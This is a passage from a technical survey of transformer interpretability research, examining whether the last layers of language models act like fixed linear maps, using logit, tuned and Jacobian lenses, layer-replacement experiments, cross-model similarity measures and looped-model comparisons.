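Suppose the residual stream has length 10 when it enters a layer, and the layer adds an update of length 1 at right angles to it. The output has a squared length of 101, of which the incoming stream contributes 100. A substitute that passes the stream through unchanged therefore accounts for 99% of the output's squared length, even if no fixed map could predict any of the update. The missing 1% can still determine the prediction, because the unembedding may respond strongly to the update's direction and weakly to the rest of the stream.

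Leaving the stream unchanged scores worse over several layers than over one. If ten layers each added such an update, all at right angles to one another, the unchanged stream would explain 91% of the variance. Scoring the updates separately from the stream avoids the problem, as does comparing next-token predictions.

### Linearity between adjacent layers

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, measured how well a linear map turns the states at one layer into the states at the next. They collected the states of many tokens as the rows of two matrices, $X$ for one layer and $Y$ for the next, subtracted the averages and scaled each matrix to a total size of 1. Their linearity score is

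$$1 - \min_A \|XA - Y\|^2$$

which equals the share of the variance in $Y$ that the best linear map explains. In GPT, Llama, OPT, BLOOM and other decoder models, the scores were close to 1.

Razzhigaev and colleagues then subtracted each state from the next, leaving only the update, and the scores fell significantly. They partly attribute the earlier near-perfect scores to the small size of the updates, as in the example above. The lower scores are the relevant ones for the fixed-map version. By definition, the score also evaluates the map on the same vectors used to fit it. With fewer vectors than dimensions, a linear map can fit anything exactly, so the score means little without a large sample.

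Making the states at adjacent layers more similar doesn't necessarily make the layers more linear. When Razzhigaev and colleagues trained small models based on the Mistral design with an extra penalty that pulled adjacent layers' states toward the same direction, the linearity scores fell at every layer. The researchers suggest that the models made up for the smaller changes with more nonlinear processing, but they haven't tested this.

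In some layers of OPT-1.3B, the linear map fits most tokens well but a few very badly. Razzhigaev and colleagues propose that rare features on those few tokens strongly affect the model's behaviour. This idea is consistent with GPT-2 Small, where some neurons in the last MLP respond strongly to only about a tenth of tokens.

### Fitting a map to the final state or the final prediction

Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, fitted maps that skip many layers at once. For each layer $l$ they looked for the matrix that brings $h_l$ closest to the final state:

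$$A_l = \arg\min_A \sum_s \|A\,h_l^{(s)} - h_L^{(s)}\|^2$$

The sum covers one random position from each of 9,000 Wikipedia sentences. The evaluation passes $A_l h_l$ through the final normalisation and unembedding and compares the result with the model's own prediction on another 3,000 sentences.

At every layer of the 48-layer GPT-2, these maps matched the model's top token more often than the logit lens did, by more than 20 percentage points up to layer 44. Even in early layers, they matched it 28–45% of the time. The skipped layers therefore do something systematic that the logit lens leaves out and a fixed matrix can partly reproduce. The maps may be somewhat worse than the best possible ones, because 9,000 examples are not many for fitting a matrix with 1,600 inputs.

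A map that gets close to the final state doesn't necessarily get close to the final prediction, because the unembedding weights some directions far more than others. The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues avoids this problem by fitting the prediction itself:

$$q_l = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(A_l h_l + b_l)\bigr)$$

They trained $A_l$ and $b_l$ to minimise the KL divergence $D(p\,\|\,q_l)$ from the model's final distribution $p$, without changing the model. The offset $b_l$ can stand in for the average of the skipped updates, which the logit lens treats as zero. Of the methods in this section, this one comes closest to directly testing the fixed-map version, because both allow a matrix and an offset.

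The offset and matrix correct a large systematic error in the logit lens. Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over many texts and compared the lens's averages with the full model's. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens was off by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence at most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits. The tuned lens had much less of this bias, and it had lower perplexity than the logit lens across models with up to 20 billion parameters.

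Neighbouring layers need similar corrections. In Pythia 12B, a map trained for one layer usually worked at nearby layers with only a modest increase in loss. Belrose and colleagues also found that the pattern of variation in the stream often changes sharply at the last layer. This agrees with the large angle by which the last layer turns the stream in Pythia models, so a good substitute for that layer must also change the stream.

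### What a fixed map recovers in GPT-2 Small

An appendix to Balogh's study of GPT-2 Small reports how often each lens's top token after each layer is the actual next token, measured on 204,800 tokens of Wikipedia text. The full model is right 39.0% of the time. The table's last column compares the tuned lens's gain over the logit lens with the full model's gain.

| Layers replaced | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Gap closed by the tuned lens |
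|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 34.4% | 37.3% | 2.9 of 4.6 points (63%) |
| 11–12 | 29.5% | 34.9% | 5.4 of 9.5 points (57%) |
| 10–12 | 22.7% | 29.7% | 7.0 of 16.3 points (43%) |
| 9–12 | 17.0% | 24.6% | 7.6 of 22.0 points (35%) |
| 7–12 | 8.6% | 16.2% | 7.6 of 30.4 points (25%) |

In this model, a fixed linear map recovers nearly two thirds of the accuracy that the last layer adds, but only a quarter of what the last six layers add. It approximates one or two layers fairly well, but is a poor substitute for those six, which make up half the stack.

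Even for the last layer, the net difference in accuracy understates how many predictions change between right and wrong. The full model is right on 1.7 points more tokens than the tuned lens is just before the last layer. Balogh also reports that 3.0% of tokens become correct for the first time at the last layer, while the other 36.0% that the full model gets right were already right at some earlier layer. Since the tuned lens was right on 37.3% just before the last layer, at least 1.3% of tokens must have gone from right to wrong. The fixed map and the real layer therefore differ in correctness on at least 4.3% of tokens.

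Some of this difference is unavoidable, because a map whose input is a single position can't copy information from others. But attention doesn't always add new information. The most important attention head in the last layer gives 45% of its attention to the start of the text. If the text always begins with the same marker, the head copies the same vector from there each time, and only the vector's weight varies. A fixed offset can reproduce the average of that contribution.

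The best fixed map might also do better than the tuned lens, whose training may stop before reaching it. Belrose and colleagues normally train each map for 250 steps of gradient descent, starting from a map that changes nothing. Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, trained a linear map to replace the MLP in GPT-2 Small's second layer. After 3,000 steps, it explained about 25% of the variance in the output, while the exact solution explained 95%. Training would have needed about 50,000 steps, because a few directions in the stream vary vastly more than the others. Each training step for the tuned lens uses far more text, so its shortfall may be much smaller.

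### The last MLP without the skip connection

Whipp's main experiment avoids the problem in the opening example by leaving the residual stream out of the score. For each MLP in three 12-layer models, Whipp recorded the input $x$ and the output $y$ at about 15,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, found the best fit $y \approx Wx + b$, and measured the share of variance it explained on held-out text. The table also gives the increase in perplexity when this fit replaces the MLP of layer 11.

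| Model | Variance explained, layer 12 | Variance explained, layer 11 | Perplexity increase from replacing the layer 11 MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 71% | 67% | 5.5 |
| Pythia-160m | 99% | 86% | 12 |
| llama-160m | 90% | 56% | 8.8 |

The last MLP is more linear than the middle ones in all three models. In GPT-2 Small, the linear fit explains only 22–40% of the variance in layers 6 to 10. The last MLP's greater linearity is some of the best evidence for the idea that a fixed linear map can replace the last layers, since a substitute that does nothing would explain none of the variance. But in GPT-2 Small, the first three MLPs are even more linear than the last, and the fit explains 99.6% of the variance in the third.

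A linear map can explain a high percentage of the total variance by fitting a few output entries that vary enormously. In GPT-2 Small's third layer, the linear fit explains 99.6% of the total variance but only 16% of the variance in the median entry, and a map with a single output direction does almost as well as the full one. The case for a linear replacement is stronger for Pythia-160m's last MLP, where four directions account for most of the fit but the map still explains 90% of the variance in the median entry.

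The perplexity column doesn't follow the other two. Replacing layer 11's MLP raises perplexity the most in Pythia-160m, where that MLP is the most linear of the three, though the models start from different perplexities. In an extreme case, the linear fit for llama-160m's first MLP explains 96% of the variance, but replacing the MLP with it raises perplexity by 76. As in the opening example, the small part that the linear map misses can matter a great deal.

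The figures for late layers are also imprecise. For the MLP in GPT-2 Small's layer 11, Whipp reports 67% in the main survey, 74% with twice as many tokens, and 43% in a test that leaves out each part of the text in turn. Whipp attributes the difference between 67% and 74% to sampling.

Whipp also fitted linear maps to one early and one deep MLP in TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters), but they explained only 4–7% of the variance. For the median entry, they did worse than predicting the average. A linear map with an offset can always predict the average, so the fits must have picked up patterns that didn't carry over to the held-out text. The scores therefore probably understate how linear these MLPs are.

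### The Jacobian lens

Fitting a map to outputs finds whatever predicts them, whether or not it causes them. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic introduced a lens that measures causes instead. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from the effect that a tiny change to the stream at layer $l$ and position $t$ has on the final stream at the same or a later position $t'$. They average this effect over positions and 1,000 texts, and then use the result in place of all later layers:

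$$\bar J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right], \qquad q_l = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(\bar J_l h_l)\bigr)$$

The Jacobian lens has no offset, and it becomes the logit lens when $\bar J_l$ is the identity matrix. If the remaining layers only added the same vector to every stream, the fixed-map version of the claim about the last layers would be exactly true, and the tuned lens could learn that vector as $b_l$. The Jacobian lens would miss the vector completely, because the derivative of a constant is zero.

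In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has to identify a planet as Mars before it can answer that its colour is "red". As depth increases, the Jacobian lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens already gives "red" about 38% of the way through the layers. It can predict a likely answer from clues in the residual stream before the model has computed it. A good score for the tuned lens therefore doesn't show that the skipped layers apply a linear map, since they might reach the same answer in several nonlinear steps.

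Gurnee and colleagues sampled 25 evenly spaced layers and gave their depth on a scale from 0 to 100. They divide the stack into three bands:

- Up to about 38, the readouts are noisy and almost never match the next token.
- From about 38 to 92, they often name concepts that the model is working with, which may appear in neither the prompt nor the next token. Gurnee and colleagues call this band the workspace.
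- After about 92, they mostly give the token that the model is about to produce. Gurnee and colleagues compare these layers to the motor system of the brain.

In one test, researchers told Claude to think about citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "orange" across a range of middle layers. In the final layers it switched to "edly", the rest of the word.

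The noise in the first band could come from the lens rather than the model, so Gurnee and colleagues ran a test that doesn't use the lens. They replaced the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions. In the early layers, the stream changed roughly in proportion to the mixture. From about 38 onward, it stayed near the state for one country as the proportions changed, then jumped to the state for the other. No linear map can turn a proportional change into a jump, so a linear map can't replace everything after the early layers. The jump stayed about equally sharp through the final layer, so the test doesn't show whether the last layers are linear.

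In the last band, $\bar J_l$ approaches the identity, and the Jacobian, tuned and logit lenses converge on the same predictions. This agreement supports the fixed-map version less than it seems to, because part of it is built in. With no layers left to skip, none of the three lenses has anything to correct. Only two or so of the 25 sampled layers lie beyond 92, so the agreement could have failed at few points. Gurnee and colleagues also say they chose the boundary of this band after the fact, without a principled definition.

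Their standard lens for Claude Sonnet 4.5 stops at the second-to-last layer because including the last layer sometimes added noise to the readouts. They suspect that the last layer mainly calibrates the next-token prediction. The lens therefore treats that layer as if it did nothing, and offers little evidence about whether a better linear map could replace it.

The Jacobian lens predicts the next token less well than the logit lens and the tuned lens through most of the network, and the tuned lens predicts it best at every depth. Gurnee and colleagues designed the Jacobian lens to show intermediate results, so they don't regard its weaker predictions as a defect. It found intermediate results more often than the other two lenses on all six sets of prompts they tried. Their comparison also suggests that the tuned lens makes little use of its matrix in early layers. The matrix there is close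 to the identity, and the lens's advantage over the logit lens comes almost entirely from the offset, which is the same for every input.

### Replies to the Jacobian lens

An outside researcher who wrote a public review at Anthropic's request offers an intuition for why the lenses differ. A tiny change to the stream leaves the later nonlinear parts in the same state, so its effect reflects what the stream already contains rather than what later layers will compute from it. The reviewer finds the evidence for intermediate results convincing, but calls the averaged Jacobian a crude approximation that will miss some concepts and produce false positives.

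The review also points out that most of the lens's advantage over the logit lens comes from counting effects on later tokens. Versions restricted to the current token did only slightly better than the logit lens at finding intermediate results. This limits what the lens can show about the last layers, which mainly predict the next token at each position.

An independent attempt to reproduce the Jacobian lens on GPT-2 failed. The test compared how high each lens ranked the model's own top token among the whole vocabulary. The logit lens ranked it higher than the Jacobian lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 layers in GPT-2 Medium. At the remaining layer, the median ranks were almost equal, at 221 and 220.

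That result is consistent with Gurnee and colleagues, who also found the Jacobian lens worse at predicting the model's next token. A second result, that the lens was also worse at predicting each of the few tokens after that, is harder to reconcile with their account because the lens's average includes effects on later positions.

The replication was small, with 60 test prompts and Jacobians averaged over 30 texts. Averaging over 150 texts changed little, and Gurnee and colleagues found that as few as ten prompts were enough for their lens to beat the others at finding intermediate results in Claude. Unusual activations at the start of each text explain part of the failure. Leaving the first 32 positions out of the average improved the typical rank in early layers from 8,320 to 408, but the logit lens still did far better. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2. The replication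 didn't test whether the lens finds intermediate results, which is the method's main purpose.

### Exact Jacobians of single layers

An averaged Jacobian can hide how a layer behaves on any one input. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, calculated exact Jacobians for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B on 1,000 samples of Wikipedia text. The Jacobian of one layer has two parts:

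$$\frac{\partial h_l}{\partial h_{l-1}} = I + R_l$$

The identity matrix $I$ comes from the skip connection, and $R_l$ comes from the layer's own computation.

Self-alignment measures the overlap between the 64 input directions that a layer amplifies most and the 64 output directions it writes to most strongly. It is 1 for a symmetric matrix, which only stretches or shrinks the residual stream along fixed perpendicular directions, and about 0.016 when the two sets of directions are unrelated. In Llama 3.1 8B, self-alignment rose from about 0.04 at layer 3 to about 0.70 at layer 30 of 32, so the late layers look simple by this measure alone.

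The simplicity disappears without the skip connection. The self-alignment of $R_l$ stayed below about 0.20 at every layer. The late layers look nearly symmetric because the identity makes up more of the whole Jacobian there. The size of $R_l$ relative to the whole Jacobian fell from 0.96 to 0.52 over the stack. The opening example showed the same effect with vectors instead of matrices.

OLMo's late layers had a self-alignment of 0.98 before training and 0.86 afterwards. Their near-symmetry therefore comes from the network's design and isn't evidence that they learned a simple function. Self-alignment also can't show whether a layer's Jacobian is fixed, because the Jacobian could be symmetric for every input and still change from one input to the next.

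Fernando and Guitchounts also multiplied the Jacobians of successive layers to see how a small change travels to the end of the stack. They measured how many directions carry the change with the effective rank,

$$\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Bigr), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the factors by which the combined matrix stretches different directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, whose stream has 4,096 dimensions, the effective rank was about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for the whole stack. They conclude that only about seven directions survive from start to finish.

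This overstates the loss, because squaring the factors gives the largest ones most of the weight. If a matrix stretched one direction a hundredfold and left the other 4,095 unchanged, its effective rank would be about 20, even though no direction would be lost. The figures do show that a small change at the start of the stack reaches the end mostly along a few strongly amplified directions, while the last layer scales directions much more evenly.

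### Maps that are exact for one input

It is possible to write a whole language model as a linear map with almost no error, but only for one input at a time. Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, does this by holding the nonlinear parts at the values they take on a particular text. Swish, a function that many models use in their MLPs, shows how this works. It multiplies a number by a factor that depends on the number itself:

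$$\mathrm{Swish}(x) = x \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(x)$$

At $x = 2$ the factor is 0.88, and at $x = -2$ it is 0.12. Multiplying by 0.88 therefore gives the right answer at $x = 2$ but a badly wrong one at $x = -2$.

Golden treats attention patterns and normalisation in the same way. The final vector $y$ is then a sum with one matrix for each token embedding $x_i$ in the text:

$$y = \sum_i D_i(x)\,x_i$$

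The matrices $D_i(x)$ depend on the whole text. For models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, the sum reproduces the model's output with a relative error below $10^{-13}$. Golden has to recalculate the matrices for every new text, and the matrices for one text aren't accurate even for a slightly changed version of it.

A matrix that reproduces a model's output exactly on one input is no evidence that one fixed matrix would work across inputs. For any nonzero vector $x$ and any vector $y$, the matrix $y x^{\top}/\|x\|^2$ turns $x$ into $y$ exactly, however complicated the process that produced $y$. Golden's matrices are more informative than this construction because they depend on the model's own weights and attention patterns. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", their main output directions correspond to plausible next words such as "most" and "first".

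The method could still directly test the claim about the last layers, since it also works for individual layers, as Golden shows. One could calculate the last layers' matrices for many texts and compare them. If the matrices were nearly the same across texts, a single fixed map could replace these layers. Large differences would count against the claim unless they affected only directions that the stream rarely uses.

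### Putting linear maps in place of pruned layers

Such a map would be useful to engineers who delete layers, because one matrix takes much less computation to run than a whole layer. Razzhigaev and colleagues replaced the most linear layers of a model, one after another, with linear maps trained to reproduce the original states. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose less than when they removed the layers without replacing them. They had trained the maps on short, simple children's stories, so the result suggests that part of what a layer does is the same across very different texts.

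The linearity score determined which layers to remove, so the result isn't specific to the last layers. It also doesn't show how much of what a layer does is preserved by the map, because any sensible substitute should do better than no replacement, and the extra training may account for part of the gain.

Whipp controlled for the effect of extra training when replacing single MLPs. In GPT-2 Small, replacing layer 11's MLP with the best linear map raised perplexity from 64.3 to 69.0. Brief training on Wikipedia text lowered this to 66.3, but the same training applied to the original MLP lowered perplexity from 64.3 to 43.9. GPT-2 had not seen Wikipedia text before, so much of the improvement came from adapting to it. The linear map has one eighth of the MLP's parameters and could adapt much less. Studies that train a model after pruning it and compare it only with the untrained original can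 therefore make the replacement look better than it is. In this case, that comparison would make training seem to undo more than half of the damage.

Attention may be easier to replace than the MLP. Yom Din and colleagues fitted separate linear maps to attention, the MLP and normalisation, and replacing attention reduced prediction accuracy least. This is surprising, since a fixed map at one position can't bring in information from another, but it agrees with the deletion results for Llama2-7B, where removing the last layer's attention did little harm and removing its MLP did a lot.

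Yom Din and colleagues also tested where linear maps can best replace layers in a 24-layer GPT-2. They kept the number of real layers fixed and either put them all at the start, with one map replacing the rest, or alternated between real layers and maps. Some of the alternating arrangements matched the full model's predictions more often. One likely reason is that a real layer can correct the errors of a map before it, but no layer follows a map at the end. The last layers are therefore not necessarily the best ones to replace, even if they are closer to linear than the middle ones.

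## Differences between model families, sizes and training stages

A linear map explains 99% of the variance in the last MLP of Pythia-160m but only 71% in GPT-2 Small, so a finding about one model may not hold for another. Showing that the claim about the last layers holds for models of any depth or family requires studies that measure several models in the same way.

### Linear maps from a shallow model to a deeper one

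Csordás and colleagues compared two models from one family, Qwen 2.5 1.5B with 28 layers and Qwen 2.5 14B with 48. They trained a separate linear map $A$ from every layer $m$ of the small model to every layer $l$ of the large one, and measured the relative error

$$\frac{\|h_l^{\text{14B}} - A\,h_m^{\text{1.5B}}\|}{\|h_l^{\text{14B}}\|}$$

The larger model's states were best predicted from layers of the smaller model at the same relative depth. This suggests that the larger model does not use its extra layers for new kinds of computation, which should have made some of its states hard to predict from any layer of the smaller one.

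This is weak evidence about the two ends, because matching layers by relative depth and matching them by distance from the end give nearly the same result there. Layer 26 of the small model, two layers from its end, would match layer 44.6 of the large model by relative depth and layer 46 by distance from the end. The streams at neighbouring layers share most of their updates, so it is hard to distinguish these two positions with a map. In the middle of the stack, the two rules differ by ten layers, so the diagonal is informative there.

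The maps also compare states rather than updates. Both models predict the same tokens from the same vocabulary, so their final states are likely to be related even if their last layers work quite differently.

### Nearest neighbours in different families

Csordás and colleagues needed two models with the same tokenizer. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, avoided this restriction by comparing which texts a layer treats as similar. They ran 2,048 web texts through 24 models from five developers, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and kept the stream at each text's last token. For each text $x$ and each layer, they found the ten other texts with the most similar streams. The similarity of two layers $f$ and $g$ is the share of these neighbours that they have in common:

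$$\frac{1}{10 \cdot 2048}\sum_x |N_f(x) \cap N_g(x)|$$

For one text about a climbing course, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of their ten neighbours. Layer 30 of the Llama model and layer 40 of the Gemma model shared six, while layers 10 and 30 of the Llama model shared none. If neighbours were chosen at random, two layers would share about 0.5% of them.

In every pair of models, layers at corresponding depths were more similar on average than other layers, though the correspondence is loose. In the example, layers 30 and 40 are both about 95% of the way through their models, but layer 10 is at 31% and layer 20 is at 48%.

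In a comparison of Llama-3.1-70B (80 layers) and Mistral-7B (32 layers), the early layers match almost one to one, while many middle layers of the larger model correspond to a few in the smaller. Wolfram and Schein find this pattern typical and put the one-to-one stretch at roughly the first 15 to 20 layers. Early processing therefore seems to take a fixed number of layers, which agrees with evidence that Pythia models of three depths all join the pieces of two-token words by layer 4. The late layers of both models resemble one another too much for this method to show whether final processing takes a fixed number of layers or a fixed share.

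The last layers were about as similar across models as the early and middle layers, so the results support a shared progression through the whole stack rather than a shared function in the last layers.

The progression also depends on the text. With strings of 100 random characters, the early and late layers of all models resembled one another, but the middle layers differed between models. The early and late layers mostly grouped strings by their last few characters, such as "Uc". The late layers may do this because random text contains nothing more useful for predicting the next character.

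### Effective depth in sixteen models

Gahtan and colleagues reduce the similarity between all of a model's layers to one number, which they call effective depth. They average each layer's stream over the positions of a passage, and collect the results for 10,000 passages as the rows of a matrix $H_l$, with the column averages subtracted. They then compare layers with centered kernel alignment (CKA):

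$$\mathrm{CKA}(H_i,H_j) = \frac{\|H_j^\top H_i\|_F^2}{\|H_i^\top H_i\|_F\,\|H_j^\top H_j\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result is 1 when the two layers arrange the passages in the same way, and 0 when they are unrelated. Effective depth is one divided by the average CKA over all $L^2$ ordered pairs of layers, including each layer paired with itself:

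$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{L^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\mathrm{CKA}(H_i,H_j)}$$

Gahtan and colleagues use an equivalent formula that groups the pairs by distance, but the reference value is easier to derive from the form used here. Suppose that every layer adds an update of the same size and that the updates are unrelated. The streams after layers $i$ and $j$, with $i<j$, then share $i$ of $j$ updates, so their CKA is $i/j$. The CKA values for all $L^2$ pairs add up to $L(L+1)/2$, so effective depth is $2L/(L+1)$.

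The table gives each family's gap below this reference. A negative gap means the streams are more varied than the reference. For the last column, Gahtan and colleagues scaled every token's stream to the same length before averaging over positions.

| Models | Layers | Effective depth | Gap | Gap with equal token lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70M to 1.4B (five models) | 6–24 | 1.23–1.46 | 23–28% | 30–42% |
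| OLMo-2, 1B to 13B (three models) | 16–40 | 1.12–1.18 | 40–41% | 40–41% |
| Qwen3.5, 0.8B to 27B (five models) | 24–64 | 1.08–1.34 | 32–44% | 43–45% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 1.47 | 24% | 41% |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 1.54 | 21% | 42% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 2.30 | −18% | 34% |

In the standard measurement, the gaps cluster by family. OLMo-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B have the same number of layers and similar sizes, but their gaps differ by 17 points. The gaps of the three OLMo-2 models differ by only one point, although the largest model has about thirteen times as many parameters as the smallest. Gahtan and colleagues conclude that a family's design and training matter more than size alone.

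Gemma-3-12B is the only model above the reference, because of its first token. At layer 7, that token's residual stream vector is 11 times as long as those at other positions, so it strongly affects the average. When all token vectors are scaled to the same length, the model falls 34% below the reference. Using only the second token of each passage gives a gap of 42%.

The same correction removes much of the clustering by family. After the correction, twelve of the sixteen models have gaps of 40–45%, and the exceptions are Gemma and the three smallest Pythia models. Within Pythia, the corrected gap rises steadily with size. Much of the apparent difference between families therefore comes from a few very long vectors, and size matters more than it appears to under the standard measurement.

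Gahtan and colleagues warn that a low effective depth does not indicate unused layers, since even the reference stays below 2. Among the Qwen3.5 models, a lower effective depth relative to the number of layers was associated with higher MMLU scores, but this comparison includes only five models, and the larger ones tend to be deeper.

Effective depth is also a poor test of what the first and last layers do. If the first 31 layers of a 32-layer model had identical streams and the last one was completely unrelated to them, effective depth would rise only from 1 to 1.06. CKA also ignores rotations, so if the last layer were a fixed map that rotated every stream in the same way, it would appear to do nothing.

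### Changes during training

Gahtan and colleagues measured models at different points in training to see when the gap appears. OLMo-2-1B had a gap of about 40% by 21 billion tokens. The gap stayed at 40–41% in OLMo-2-7B between 412 billion and 3.5 trillion tokens, and at 40–43% in OLMo-2-13B from before training to 5 trillion tokens. But in Pythia-1.4B, it fell from about 44% at 2 billion tokens to 26% at 300 billion.

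The fall in Pythia may come from long vectors that develop during training. When the token vectors are given equal length, the final Pythia-1.4B model has a gap of 42%, close to its early value. Applying the same correction to earlier versions of the model would test this explanation.

The gap in OLMo-2-13B before training shows that a model can have highly similar streams without having learned anything. Gahtan and colleagues found that effective depth divided by the number of layers differed by at most 0.018 between random and trained weights in nine models. That division makes large changes look small. Training raised the gap from about 21% to 44% in Qwen3.5-2B and lowered it from about 43% to 24% in Llama-3.1-8B. The architecture keeps effective depth low, but training can still raise or lower it substantially.

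Instruction tuning changed the ratio of effective depth to layers by at most 0.002 in the three models Gahtan and colleagues tested. Wolfram and Schein also found little change in Gemma-2-9B on web text. But on prompts that test instruction following, the late layers of the original and instruction-tuned models were much less similar. They suggest that late layers contribute more to the behavior this training targets, or that the developer trained only those layers. What the last layers do can change without any change in architecture, and web text may not reveal this.

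### Parallel layers, dropout and layer size

Swapping the last two layers disrupts Pythia models more than GPT-2 models, possibly because Pythia runs each layer's attention and MLP in parallel. The first MLP that can use a layer's attention output is therefore in the next layer, and swapping the last two layers puts that MLP before the attention it depends on. In GPT-2, the MLP follows the attention within each layer, so the swap keeps each pair in the right order. This is only a plausible mechanism, but it would also help explain why removing the last layer disrupts Pythia 6.9B less than the swap disrupts Pythia models.

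Another possible explanation for GPT-2's tolerance of a layer swap is dropout, which sets random entries of a layer's output to zero during training. GPT-2 was trained with dropout, but Pythia was not. Training with parts of each update missing may make a model more robust in general, but dropout never changes the order of layers, so it doesn't specifically explain why GPT-2 tolerates a swap.

GPT-2 also has smaller layers for its size. GPT-2 XL has roughly 1.5 billion parameters spread over 48 layers of about 31 million each, while Pythia-1.4B has 24 layers of about 50 million. Each GPT-2 layer may therefore do less, and misplacing it may matter less. Layer size can't fully explain Pythia's sensitivity to order, because Pythia-6.9B was also less robust than Llama2-7B to having its middle layers rearranged, and those two models have the same number of layers and almost the same size. The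 parallel design or the training data could account for that difference. Separating these causes would require training models that differ in only one of them.

### The position of normalisation

For normalisation, such an experiment exists. Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, trained two Llama-type models with 130 million parameters and 12 layers. One used pre-norm. The other used post-norm, the older design, which adds the update first and then normalises the stream itself:

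$$h = \mathrm{Norm}\bigl(h_{\text{in}} + f(h_{\text{in}})\bigr)$$

Here $f$ is attention or the MLP. In the pre-norm model, deleting almost any single layer after the first made little difference to accuracy on ARC's easier questions. In the post-norm model, deleting early layers did little harm, but the later layers were critical. So the position of normalisation can reverse which end of the stack is easier to remove. The ensemble claim requires the start of the stack to be robust to deletion, which pre-norm models lack and which is more typical of post-norm models. This robustness doesn't show that early post-norm layers form an ensemble, because their outputs were also very similar to their inputs, and layers that do little are easy to delete.

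Sun and colleagues explain the pattern by how strongly a layer responds to its input. In a pre-norm model, the Jacobian of each part is

$$I + \frac{\partial f}{\partial\,\mathrm{Norm}(h)}\,\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{Norm}(h)}{\partial h}$$

The last factor shrinks as the residual stream grows, because normalisation divides by the stream's size. Sun and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions about the weights and states, the stream's variance grows at least linearly and at most exponentially with depth. When growth is close to the exponential limit, deep layers have Jacobians close to the identity matrix, and Sun and colleagues conclude that these layers contribute little.

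That doesn't follow, because a layer that added the same large vector to every stream would also have an identity Jacobian. By the same argument, layers should become steadily less important with depth, but removing the last layer of Llama2-7B nearly doubled its perplexity. Pre-norm can help explain why layers in the second half are easy to remove, but something else must explain why the last one isn't.

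As a remedy, Sun and colleagues multiply the normalised input of layer $l$ by $1/\sqrt{l}$, which slows the growth of the stream. Perplexity fell from 17.02 to 15.71 in a one-billion-parameter model, and in a 130-million-parameter model the damage from deleting a single layer varied less across the stack. However, *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found no clear increase in the use of later layers with this method, and evidence that it concentrates computation earlier, so a better loss does not prove that the late layers do more. Starting with a shallow model and adding layers during training did increase the use of depth by most measures.

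The $1/\sqrt{l}$ scaling may also stop helping in very deep models. In *LayerRoPE* (2026), which proposes a competing method, models with this scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, while ordinary pre-norm models improved up to 256 layers.

### Models that loop their middle layers

Some designers build a difference between the ends and the middle into the model. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters and only eight distinct layers. Two run once at the start (the prelude $P$), four run repeatedly in the middle (the core $R$), and two run once at the end (the coda $C$). With $x$ as the input tokens and $s_0$ as a random starting state,

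$$e = P(x), \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}), \qquad p = C(s_r)$$

With $r = 32$ repetitions, the model applies 132 layers. Geiping and colleagues chose this structure because earlier studies had found that the first and last layers differ from the middle ones and that middle layers are interchangeable. Their choice is therefore not independent support for those findings.

Comparing performance is a better test. *Towards Looped Models Done Right* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares two looped models, each trained on 336 billion tokens. Both have 28 distinct layers and apply 112 in total, counting repeats. One runs the whole stack four times. The other runs the first eight layers once, the next twelve eight times, and the last eight once.

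| Test | Whole stack looped | Middle looped | 112 distinct layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 20.8 | 32.8 | 47.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 55.0 | 62.0 | 64.2 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 36.4 | 39.0 | 40.9 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 46.3 | 47.3 | 54.9 |
| TriviaQA (knowledge) | 28.5 | 28.6 | 38.8 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 29.9 | 28.7 | 42.1 |

Looping only the middle layers helped most with mathematics and made little difference to knowledge. Huang and colleagues suggest that separate first and last layers can specialise in reading the input and producing the output, while the core is used for reasoning. But the model that loops only the middle also repeats a smaller core twice as often, which could explain the gain on its own. Testing a model with all the separate layers at one end would show whether having them at both ends matters.

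The model with 112 distinct layers did best on all ten tests in the study, including the six shown here. This shows that one repeated block can't fully replace distinct middle layers, but it doesn't prove that middle layers need different functions, because the 112-layer model also has about four times as many parameters. *Loo-P beyond Language* (2026) also reports that, in language modelling, the training loss of its looped model stayed 1.53% above that of a model without loops.

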